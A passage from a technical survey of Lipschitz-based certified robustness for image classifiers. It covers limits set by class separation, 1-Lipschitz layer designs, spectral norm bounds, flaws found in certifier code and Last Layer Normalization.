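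Changing the final layer while keeping the same features would not raise the limit on r. If every class has a feature vector with a guaranteed radius r in feature space, the balls of radius r around these vectors cannot overlap, so the vectors are at least 2r apart. The inequality above also holds for vectors shorter than 1, so it gives the same limit on r.

The same formula appears in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018). The paper models the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud around a centre and approximates robustness by half the smallest distance between centres. If the centres add up to zero and the longest has squared length C, this is at most √(KC/(2(K − 1))), which equals the radius above when C = 1. The result describes average distances in feature space. The guaranteed radius in input space comes from a separate step, which combines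 the sphere bound with the pairwise certificate for a 1-Lipschitz feature map.

The simplex also shows how much the choice of certificate matters for the same network. The margin at h(x) = w_y is K/(K − 1). The matrix of class directions has spectral norm √(K/(K − 1)), which is close to 1 for large K, while the stacking rule gives a bound of √K.

| K | Pairwise constants | Joint constant from the spectral norm | Per-class constants | Joint constant from stacking |
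|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.556 | 0.248 |
| 100 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.505 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.501 | 0.022 |

Here the per-class certificate is smaller than the joint one if the joint constant is computed directly from the matrix. Only the values in the last column depend strongly on K, and that dependence comes entirely from stacking.

### Too few feature dimensions

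A regular simplex with K points needs K − 1 dimensions, so arranging 1,000 classes this way takes at least 999 features. If the number of features m is smaller than K − 1, the class directions cannot all be equally far apart, and a theorem by Rankin limits the smallest distance between them to √2.

The proof is close to the one that Fickus and colleagues use. Any set of at least m + 2 vectors in m dimensions satisfies a linear relation whose coefficients add up to zero but are not all zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two separate groups of vectors whose positively weighted sums equal the same vector s. The squared length of s is then a positively weighted sum of inner products between the two groups. Since it cannot be negative, at least one of those inner products is zero or positive, so those two unit vectors are at most √2 apart.

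A distance of √2 gives a common radius of 1/√2, the value the simplex approaches as K grows. The m coordinate directions and their negatives achieve this radius with K = 2m classes, and *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric* (2020) notes that removing up to m − 2 of these points leaves an optimal arrangement. So 500 features can give 1,000 classes a radius of 0.7071, compared with 0.7075 for 999 features. For ten classes, reducing nine features to five lowers the radius from 0.745 to 0.707.

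This arrangement does make the joint certificate worse. Its matrix of class directions has spectral norm √2, consistent with the lower bound √(K/m), and the margin is 1. The joint radius is therefore 1/(√2 · √2) = 0.5, while the pairwise constants still give a radius of 0.707.

When K > 2m, the smallest distance must be less than √2, as *Bounds for codes and designs in complex subspaces* (2008) states in its version of Rankin's theorem. How much less depends heavily on m. With two features, the class directions lie on a circle and the best common radius is sin(π/K), which is 0.309 for ten classes, 0.031 for 100 and 0.003 for 1,000.

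In higher dimensions the decline is much slower, as a calculation with random directions shows. The probability that two random directions in m dimensions have an inner product above t is at most e^(−mt²/2). There are fewer than K²/2 pairs of classes, so for t = 2√(ln K / m) the expected number of pairs above t is less than one half. Some arrangement therefore has no such pair, and its common radius is at least

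√(1/2 − √(ln K / m)),

as long as the expression under the outer root is positive. For 1,000 classes and 100 features, one tenth as many features as classes, this guarantees a radius of 0.487. The number of classes enters only through its logarithm. The circle and random-direction figures are elementary calculations, not results reported by the packing papers.

If the features can fill a ball of radius B instead of the unit ball, every radius in this calculation is multiplied by B. But a 1-Lipschitz feature map cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so the distances between the classes in input space limit how large the radii can be.

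### Class separation as the limit

If two inputs with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them overlap, so no classifier can be correct and robust at that radius for both. If all classes are at least 2ε apart, a Lipschitz certificate can in principle guarantee the correct prediction within ε of every input, however many classes there are.

Yang and colleagues prove this with distance-based scores similar to those Zhang and colleagues use for binary inputs. Up to scale, f_i(x) is minus the distance from x to the nearest point of class i, so f_i is 1-Lipschitz. At a point of class y, f_y is 0 and every other score is at most −2ε, so the per-class certificate gives a radius of 2ε/(1 + 1) = ε.

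The Euclidean joint constant does not reveal this result. Far from all the data, moving further away increases all K distances at almost the same rate, so the gradients of the scores nearly coincide and the joint constant is √K. When the nearest rival class is exactly 2ε away, the joint certificate is only ε√(2/K), which is 0.447ε for ten classes and 0.045ε for 1,000. The same thing happens in the shared-gradient example, but this classifier makes useful predictions.

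*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* extends the exact signed-distance certificate from two classes to any number of classes. The predicted class gets the score d(x), the exact distance from x to the boundary, and all other classes get the score 0. If two inputs x and x′ are in the same class, the gap between any two scores changes by at most |d(x) − d(x′)|, which is at most ‖x − x′‖. If they are in different classes, the gap changes by at most d(x) + d(x′), which is also at most ‖x − x′‖ because the straight line between the inputs crosses the boundary. Every gap therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the certified radius is d(x). K does not appear in the proof because at most two of the K scores are nonzero at the two inputs.

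A small change to these scores also gives a joint certificate that hardly depends on K. Subtract the average score from each score and multiply the results by √(K/(K − 1)). Within one class, the length of the change in the score vector is then |d(x) − d(x′)|. Between two classes, its square is

d(x)² + d(x′)² + 2d(x)d(x′)/(K − 1) ≤ (d(x) + d(x′))².

The joint constant is therefore at most 1. The margin is √(K/(K − 1)) · d(x), so the joint certificate is √(K/(2(K − 1))) · d(x). The factor is the same as for the simplex. For any decision boundary, there is a set of scores whose joint certificate is more than 70% of the true distance. This extension is a new calculation based on the published construction.

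Input space can contain an enormous number of separated classes. For example, any two different 28 × 28 images with pixel values 0 and 1 are at least 1 apart in Euclidean distance, so each of the 2^784 possible images (about 10^236) could be its own class with a certified radius of 0.5.

The radii that can be certified on real data depend on how close the classes are. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. For 95% of the images, this distance was at least 4.06 in MNIST and 4.58 in CIFAR-10, so some classifier could certify them at half those distances, or radii of about 2.0 and 2.3. The CIFAR-10 radius is about 16 times 36/255, one of the radii at which Singla and colleagues report certified accuracy.

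Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled training images, rather than a percentile. It was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, more than twice the usual attack sizes of 0.1 and 0.031, respectively. For SVHN, which has 73,257 training images of house numbers, they first had to remove three images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. The smallest distance was then 0.094, also more than twice the attack size of 0.031.

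None of these measurements covers a problem with 1,000 classes. Finer labels can reduce the separation between classes. If we divide the class "dog" into 100 breeds, pairs of similar images that used to share a label now have different ones, so the smallest distance between classes cannot increase. The size of this effect depends on the images and labels, not on K alone.

When classes are closer than 2ε, the best achievable accuracy depends on which examples conflict. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computes it for a finite data set by listing every group of differently labelled examples that an attacker could move to the same point. At such a point, the probabilities that a classifier gives to the labels cannot add up to more than 1. For three equally common examples from different classes, the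 best robust accuracy is therefore 1/3 if all three can be moved to a common point. If any two can be moved to a common point but all three cannot, a classifier that chooses labels at random can reach 1/2. A deterministic classifier, such as one with a Lipschitz certificate, can get only one of the three right in either case. With K equally common examples that all conflict with each other, its best accuracy is 1/K, so overlap can reduce accuracy more as the number of classes grows.

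When the classes are separated, a suitable classifier exists, but training still has to find it. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity* shows one obstacle using only two classes in the plane. Two hidden units could represent an ideal boundary with a right-angled corner, but the certificate missed robust points near the corner because the network's level curves had the same sharp bend. A trained network needed 200 hidden units to certify almost all the points.

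Generalization is another obstacle. Huster and colleagues expect their distance-based classifier to generalize poorly. However, they found that networks trained with a penalty on the Lipschitz bound had similar certificates on training and validation data, which suggests that those networks were too inflexible. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy for networks trained to resist attacks. These findings are compatible because they concern different training methods. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which uses 1-Lipschitz classifiers, the amount of training data explains much of the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalize.

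## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the shared network

In most classifiers, all K classes share every layer except the last. The shared layers turn the input x into features h(x), and the last layer turns those features into K scores. Every bound on the gap between two scores contains the Lipschitz constant of h as a factor. If the bound on that constant is twice as large as it needs to be, every certified radius is halved, regardless of the number of classes.

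### The product of the layer constants

The shared network h applies n layers in sequence, where layer i has Lipschitz constant c_i. Two inputs a distance d apart are at most c_1·d apart after the first layer and at most c_2·c_1·d apart after the second. Continuing through all n layers shows that the Lipschitz constant of h is at most c_1·c_2·…·c_n.

Most layers consist of a linear map Wx + b followed by an activation function. The bias b cancels when we subtract two outputs, so the constant of the linear part is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. ReLU has constant 1, because |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| is at most |a − b|. For a ReLU network, the bound is therefore the product of the spectral norms.

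A convolution is also a linear map, but its spectral norm can differ from the norm of its kernel, the small array of weights that slides over the image. The kernel (½, ½) has Euclidean norm 0.71, but the convolution has spectral norm 1 because averaging neighbouring pixels leaves a uniform image unchanged. If the image wraps around at its edges (circular padding), the Fourier transform splits a convolution with c channels into one c × c matrix for each spatial frequency, as Brau and colleagues describe. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among these matrices.

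The product is usually much larger than the true constant. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, explain that this happens because a single direction of maximal expansion determines each layer's constant, and these directions typically do not line up from one layer to the next. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Both have spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. With a ReLU in between, the true constant is still 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million and the true constant remains 1.

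Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and each combination can give the network a different slope. A network with 100 units has up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30.

The Lipschitz bound has to be constrained during training, so that the optimizer searches for weights that fit the data and also give a small bound. Dividing each layer's weights by their spectral norm after training does not help, because the margins shrink along with the bound, as with any rescaling of the scores.

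### Estimating the norms and penalizing them

Power iteration is the usual way to estimate a spectral norm. It starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv, and reports ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. Each iteration multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates and the ratio approaches ‖W‖. Weights change little between training steps, so an implementation can keep v and run only one or two iterations per training step.

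Training can use the estimate in several ways. It can rescale any matrix whose norm exceeds a threshold after each update, or put the estimated bound for the whole network into the loss, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did. Parseval networks, an early design by Cisse and colleagues, instead add a penalty for each weight matrix,

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when WᵀW = I. For a square matrix this means that W is orthogonal: all its singular values are 1, and it preserves the length of every vector.

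Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this penalty alone, with β and the learning rate both ½, is exactly one step of the Björck–Bowie algorithm, a standard method for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The step replaces W with W + ½W(I − WᵀW), which changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. Four steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

During training, the classification loss moves the weight matrices away from orthogonality and the penalty moves them back toward it, so they end up only approximately orthogonal. Prach and Lampert therefore list methods that use such a penalty as giving no formal guarantee. A certificate still requires a proved bound on the Lipschitz constant of every layer of the trained network.

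### Building each layer to be 1-Lipschitz

A parameterized layer avoids this problem. The optimizer updates an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer computes its weight matrix from θ using a formula that always gives a spectral norm of at most 1. The network therefore stays 1-Lipschitz throughout training, apart from numerical error.

The exponential map is one such formula. Start with any square matrix θ and form A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A. The weight matrix is

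Q = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

Transposing every term gives Qᵀ = exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A). Hence QᵀQ = I, so Q is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, A has zeros on its diagonal and −a and a off it, and Q is the rotation by the angle a. In higher dimensions, the map also produces rotations but no reflections.

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) derives the same map from a point u that moves with velocity Au. Its squared length changes at the rate 2u·Au, which is zero when A is skew-symmetric, so the point stays at the same distance from the origin. The exponential follows this motion exactly. A single straight step to u + Au would not preserve length, because the squared length becomes ‖u‖² + ‖Au‖². Using the velocity at the midpoint between the start and end of the step gives the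 Cayley transform, which is also orthogonal and replaces the infinite series with one matrix inversion.

A program has to cut the series off, and with a = 1, stopping at A²/2 gives a matrix with spectral norm 1.118, so the layer's Lipschitz constant would exceed 1 by almost 12%. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues describe a convolutional version, SOC, which scales A to spectral norm 1 and uses five terms in training and twelve afterwards. In the same two-dimensional example, five terms give a norm of 0.994, and twelve terms are accurate to about one part in a billion.

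Their comparison covers seven designs for convolutional layers:

| Design | How the layer becomes 1-Lipschitz | Main cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | Exponential of a skew-symmetric kernel | Several convolutions for each input |
| Cayley | Cayley transform at each spatial frequency | Fourier transforms and one matrix inversion per frequency |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) at each frequency | Ten rounds of Newton's method, and memory that grows with image size |
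| BCOP | A k × k kernel built from 2k − 1 orthogonalized matrices | Iterative orthogonalization of each matrix |
| AOL | Rescaled columns of an arbitrary matrix | Some directions shrink unless the columns are orthogonal |
| CPL | A step down the slope of a convex function | Two convolutions and an estimate of the spectral norm |
| SLL | A CPL-type step with AOL's rescaling | Two convolutions |

SOC, Cayley, LOT and BCOP aim for exactly orthogonal layers, which also make the product of the layer norms a tight bound. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so no particular direction has to line up with one in the next layer. A layer constrained only to spectral norm 1 may shrink most directions. If 20 consecutive layers each shrink some part of the signal by 20%, only about 1% of that part remains, although the certificate still divides by a constant of 1.

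AOL, by Prach and Lampert, is much simpler. It takes any matrix P, adds up the absolute values in each row i of PᵀP to get s_i, and divides column i of P by √s_i. The result has norm at most 1. This is because ‖Pw‖² is the sum of (PᵀP)_ij·w_i·w_j over all i and j, and |w_i w_j| is at most (w_i² + w_j²)/2, so the sum is at most s_1·w_1² + s_2·w_2² + …. If w_i = v_i/√s_i, then Pw is the rescaled matrix applied to v, and the bound equals ‖v‖². For example, if P has columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both row sums are 1.6 and the rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.5, so it halves the length of vectors along one direction. If the columns of P are orthogonal, the rescaled matrix preserves all lengths. Such matrices can produce larger margins, so training moves towards them even though the method doesn't require orthogonality.

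CPL, the convex potential layer of Meunier and colleagues, is 1-Lipschitz without being orthogonal. It computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU or another non-decreasing activation with constant 1. The term Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is the gradient of a convex function, so where σ has a derivative, the matrix of derivatives of this term is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖². Multiplying by 2/‖W‖² puts them between 0 and 2, and subtracting the result from the identity puts them between −1 and 1.

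### Updating the orthogonal matrices directly

Training with the exponential or Cayley formula requires evaluating it for every layer at every step and differentiating through it. The LipNeXt architecture (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead stores an orthogonal matrix X as the weight itself and changes it only in ways that keep it orthogonal.

An ordinary gradient step X − ηG, where G is the gradient and η the learning rate, would generally make X non-orthogonal. LipNeXt first removes the part of G that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices by subtracting X(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2. It then uses the remainder to compute a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ and replaces X with X·exp(Δ), which is orthogonal because X and exp(Δ) both are.

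The advantage over the exponential parameterization is that Δ represents only one step, while A represents the whole weight matrix. Learning rates for large models are around 0.001, so Δ is usually tiny and a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt stops at Δ²/2 if the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, adds one more term below 0.25 and another below 1, and computes the full exponential for larger steps. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

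A direct calculation shows that stopping at Δ²/2 below the 0.05 threshold stretches X by at most about two parts in ten million per step, but these errors can build up over the many thousands of steps in training. At the end of each epoch, LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, which sets every singular value back to 1.

This method updates matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues used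 this design to train networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million.

### Activations that preserve the gradient

Orthogonal weights alone do not make the bound tight, because ReLU also shrinks the gradient. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs, so the gradient passing back through a layer loses its components at units that are off. If half the units are off in each of ten layers and the gradient is spread evenly over them, its length shrinks by a factor of 32. The scores then change far more slowly than the bound allows, so the certified radius is much smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

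The absolute value |x| is a small example of this loss. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). But if both linear layers must have spectral norm 1, the first produces (x, −x)/√2 and the second adds the two entries after the ReLU and divides by √2, so the output is |x|/2. Any certified radius based on this output is half as large as one based on |x|.

Sorting activations avoid this. MaxMin groups the units into pairs and outputs the larger value of each pair first, and GroupSort sorts larger groups in the same way. Applied to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2. Subtracting the second entry from the first and dividing by √2 recovers |x|. Sorting only changes the order of the entries, so it preserves the length of the gradient. It is also 1-Lipschitz, because sorting two vectors never moves them further apart.

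Anil, Lucas and Grosse, who introduced GroupSort in 2019, proved that networks with this activation and suitably constrained weights can approximate any Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues note that the proof uses ℓ∞ constraints and does not carry over directly to Euclidean ones. They also cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. ReLU is therefore a handicap in plain stacks of layers, but not in every architecture. Both theorems cover functions with a single output, and whether similar results hold for functions that output a vector of K scores remains open. In preliminary experiments, Prach and colleagues found that even CPL and SLL layers, which already contain an activation, performed better with MaxMin layers between them.

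### Residual connections, normalization and attention

Some standard components of modern networks have to change before the product of the layers' constants gives a useful bound. An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x). If g has constant 1, the block can have constant 2, and 20 such blocks give a bound of about a million. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, replaces the sum with a weighted average of x and g(x), or applies g to half the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Batch normalization divides by the spread of the features, which can stretch them by a large factor, so the library replaces it with a layer that only subtracts the mean.

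Attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. A transformer represents an image or text as a list of tokens, each a vector of numbers, and attention computes each output as a weighted average of these tokens. The weights are a softmax of inner products between tokens, so the input determines both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

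If three tokens are the single numbers 0, t and −t, and all the learned matrices are 1, the first token gives equal weight to all three and its output is 0. Raising the first token slightly increases its weight on t and decreases its weight on −t. Differentiating the formula shows that the output rises (1 + 2t²)/3 times as fast as the token. This rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every t. If all the inputs lie in a bounded range, the constant is finite but grows with the size of the range.

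Researchers have proposed Lipschitz replacements for attention. One uses squared distances instead of inner products, but its bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

### Bounding several layers at once

Semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimization over matrices, can avoid the looseness of the layer product without changing the network. The best-known version is LipSDP. Let Δx be the difference between two inputs, and let Δv and Δφ be the resulting differences in what a ReLU unit receives and what it outputs. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so Δφ lies between 0 and Δv, and therefore

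Δφ · (Δv − Δφ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives every unit i a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest L for which

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − 2 · Σ λ_i Δφ_i(Δv_i − Δφ_i) ≥ 0

holds for all values of Δx and Δφ, where Δf is the difference between the outputs. The sum is never negative for a real ReLU network, so the condition implies ‖Δf‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖. The left-hand side is quadratic in Δx and Δφ, so requiring it to be non-negative is the same as requiring a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. A solver can search for L² and the multipliers under that constraint.

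In the example of two layers that undo each other, the first layer multiplies each coordinate by a and the second by b, where (a, b) is (2, ½) for one coordinate and (½, 2) for the other. If each unit's multiplier is b² and L = 1, the left-hand side becomes the sum of b²(aΔx − Δφ)² over both coordinates, which cannot be negative. LipSDP therefore proves the true constant of 1, while the layer product gives 4.

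ul Abdeen and colleagues' method is hard to apply to large networks because its computation grows with the cube of the number of activation units. A fully connected network with 1,024 hidden units is manageable, but a single convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 units and needs about 260,000 times as much computation. The method is also hard to use in training because the optimization problem is no longer convex when the weights are also variables.

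ul Abdeen and colleagues reduce the cost by splitting the condition into a separate one for each layer. However, the best solution they derive for each layer is just its squared spectral norm, so multiplying the results gives the layer product again. The improvement in LipSDP comes from treating the layers together. They also require the multipliers to form a diagonal matrix, as in the condition above, because the original paper allowed a more general matrix and later work found counterexamples to that version.

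### When the computed constant is too small

Power iteration underestimates ‖W‖ whenever it stops early, since ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ is at most ‖W‖ for every nonzero vector v. The errors multiply across layers. If each estimate in a 20-layer network is 1% too low, the product is 0.99^20 ≈ 0.818 times its correct value, and the certified radius is about 22% too large. Power iteration may also converge to the wrong value if the starting vector has no component in the most-stretched direction.

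Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this n times. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the 2^n-th root of the final Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For a 2 × 2 matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the bound is 2.24 at the start, 2.03 after one step and 2.001 after two. Power iteration on the same matrix, starting halfway between the two singular directions, gives 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997.

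Gram iteration converges quickly because a matrix's Frobenius norm is at most the square root of its rank times its spectral norm, and the final root shrinks this factor toward 1. After eleven steps, the bound for a layer with 128 units is at most 0.12% too high, and the combined bound for eight such layers is less than 1% too high. These figures were calculated directly and ignore rounding.

Estimates based on samples are not certificates either. CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, computes the gradient at random points near an input and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the largest slope. The estimate can be too low if the steepest region is small. If that region fills a millionth of the ball around the input, for example, a thousand random samples will all miss it 99.9% of the time, but an attacker can search for it. CLEVER is useful for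 comparing networks, but its estimate does not rule out a successful perturbation.

Software bugs can also invalidate a guarantee whose proof is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three such flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a method that trains a network with its Lipschitz bound built into the loss. The most serious was in the power iteration, where the code added 10^−9 to the length of the vector before normalizing it, to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights were very small, this number was larger than the length, and the estimate of the spectral norm came out too low.

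To exploit this, they trained an unprotected MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The GloRo code then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. Someone could therefore publish a fragile network with a false certificate that anyone running the standard code would confirm.

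The second flaw involved ties. If all the scores for an input were equal, the code certified the prediction at every radius, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues could find such inputs by searching for ones whose scores were all zero. The third flaw came from rounding. For extremely small weights, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0, which made every certified radius infinite.

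They then wrote a certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved its code correct with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. On networks trained normally with GloRo, the safe bounds lowered certified robust accuracy only slightly. It was 95.40% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, which is 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points below the figures from the GloRo code. Power iteration had evidently come close to the true norms of these networks. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, but this needs to be done only once per network.

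The MNIST network also shows that the layer product can be a tight bound when training keeps it small. The certifier proved 95.74% of the predictions stable at radius 0.3, and attacks showed that at most another 1.72 percentage points could be stable.

Boissin and colleagues found similar problems when they tested layers for their library. The original version of HouseHolder, an activation meant to preserve length, lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its constant was √2 instead of 1. For ten such layers, the product of the constants is 32, but a certificate that assumes 1-Lipschitz layers uses 1. They also noticed that the proof for SOC assumes circular padding, while its code pads images with zeros. They consider the effect on the Lipschitz constant hard to determine.

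Even the verified certifier's proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds every result to floating-point precision. This issue is more pressing for LipNeXt, which trains in reduced precision. Brau and colleagues point out that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

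## The last layer and the constants of class pairs

Once the shared layers have a proved Lipschitz constant, the last layer determines the certified radius for each score gap. That layer is linear, so we can find its Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes exactly, with almost no computation. In 2021, Singla and colleagues used these constants to drop a constraint that earlier 1-Lipschitz networks had placed on the last layer. On a problem with 100 classes, this raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points.

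### The distance between two rows

Write the classifier as

f(x) = W h(x) + b,

where h is the shared network, with m features and constant 1, W is a K × m matrix, and b contains one offset per class. Row w_i belongs to class i, so f_i(x) = w_i·h(x) + b_i. Between two inputs x and x′, the gap between classes i and j changes by

(f_i − f_j)(x) − (f_i − f_j)(x′) = (w_i − w_j)·(h(x) − h(x′)).

The offsets cancel. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most ‖w_i − w_j‖ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, which is at most ‖w_i − w_j‖ · ‖x − x′‖ because h is 1-Lipschitz. Hence L_ij ≤ ‖w_i − w_j‖, and the pairwise certificate for a predicted class y becomes

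r = min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

If h has constant c instead of 1, every denominator is multiplied by c.

The joint certificate for the same network divides the margin by √2 · ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. This certificate is never larger than the pairwise one, because w_i − w_j equals Wᵀ(e_i − e_j) and so has length at most √2 · ‖W‖.

For example, a last layer with three classes and two features might have the rows w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and w_3 = (0, −1). The matrix WᵀW then has eigenvalues 2 and 1, so ‖W‖ = √2 and the joint certificate divides the margin by √2‖W‖ = 2 for every pair of classes.

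| Pair | Row distance ‖w_i − w_j‖ | √2 · ‖W‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.894 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.414 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.897 | 2 |

Suppose the offsets are zero and an input has features (0.8, 0). Its scores are 0.8, 0.48 and 0, so the classifier predicts class 1. The pairwise certificate is the smaller of 0.32/0.894 = 0.358 and 0.8/1.414 = 0.566. The joint certificate is 0.32/2 = 0.16. The pairwise value is exact in feature space, because the nearest tie, at (0.64, 0.32), is 0.358 away.

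The gain is largest for rivals that resemble the predicted class. If w_j is close to w_y, the two scores are usually close, so the gap is small, but the scores also rise and fall together. The row distance accounts for this, whereas the joint certificate divides the small gap by the same number it would use for two unrelated classes.

### The case against orthogonal rows

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks had an orthogonal last layer, like all their other layers, so the rows of W had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other. This gives ‖W‖ = 1 and the usual certified radius of margin/√2. The pairwise formula gives the same radius, since perpendicular rows of length 1 are √2 apart.

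Singla and colleagues argue that this constraint makes it harder to learn many classes. When a training step raises the score of class l on one of its images, the row w_l has to turn because it cannot get longer. The K − 1 other rows then have to turn too, to stay perpendicular to it, and the network loses some of what it had learned about their classes. Each row must be perpendicular to nine others on a ten-class problem and to 99 others on a 100-class problem.

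The argument as stated is too strong, because some updates change one row without changing the others. A row that must be perpendicular to K − 1 others can still turn freely within the remaining m − K + 1 dimensions, which is 413 dimensions for 512 features and 100 classes. With only 100 features, one dimension remains, so the row cannot turn unless the others move.

However, the blocked directions are often the ones needed to correct errors. If the network confuses an image of class l with class j, the score w_j·h(x) is high, so the image's features point partly along w_j. Turning w_l towards these features would raise the correct score, but w_l cannot turn towards w_j unless w_j moves away. The constraint therefore interferes most with classes that look alike, and a problem with more classes is likely to have more that look alike.

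### Last Layer Normalization

Singla and colleagues replaced the orthogonal last layer with a procedure they call Last Layer Normalization (LLN):

1. The optimizer updates an ordinary matrix W without constraints.
2. The network divides each row by its length, which gives n_i = w_i/‖w_i‖.
3. The score of class i is f_i(x) = n_i·h(x) + b_i.
4. The certificate divides each gap f_y(x) − f_j(x) by ‖n_y − n_j‖ and takes the smallest result.

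The rows keep length 1, but each can change direction independently of the others. If the angle between two rows is θ, the distance between them is 2·sin(θ/2), which is close to 0 when they point in nearly the same direction, √2 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The pairwise certificate would also be valid without the second step. Singla and colleagues tried omitting it and found that the rows often grew long and the certificates became smaller. Rescaling all the scores leaves the radius unchanged, so length alone cannot explain the smaller certificates. A likely explanation is that longer rows reduce the cross-entropy loss without moving the decision boundary, so training does less to separate the classes in feature space. Fixing the length of each row at 1 prevents the network from reducing the loss this way.

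LLN keeps every score 1-Lipschitz, because n_i has length 1 and h is 1-Lipschitz. The per-class certificate, half the margin, therefore remains valid, and the pairwise certificate is at least as large because no two rows are more than 2 apart. But LLN does not preserve the joint bound of 1, since the spectral norm of the last layer can be as large as √K. Dividing the margin by √2 could therefore produce false certificates. In the three-row example, it would overstate the radius between classes 2 and 3 by 34%, because their rows are 1.897 apart.

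### With and without normalization

Singla and colleagues measured the effect by training LipConvnet networks, a family of 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks with 5 to 40 layers, once with an orthogonal last layer and once with LLN. All the networks used SOC convolutions and the MaxMin activation. They were trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. The table shows the change in percentage points when LLN replaces the orthogonal layer. "Certified" means certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141.

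| Layers | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3.15 | +4.07 | 0.00 | +0.40 |
| 10 | +3.16 | +3.93 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
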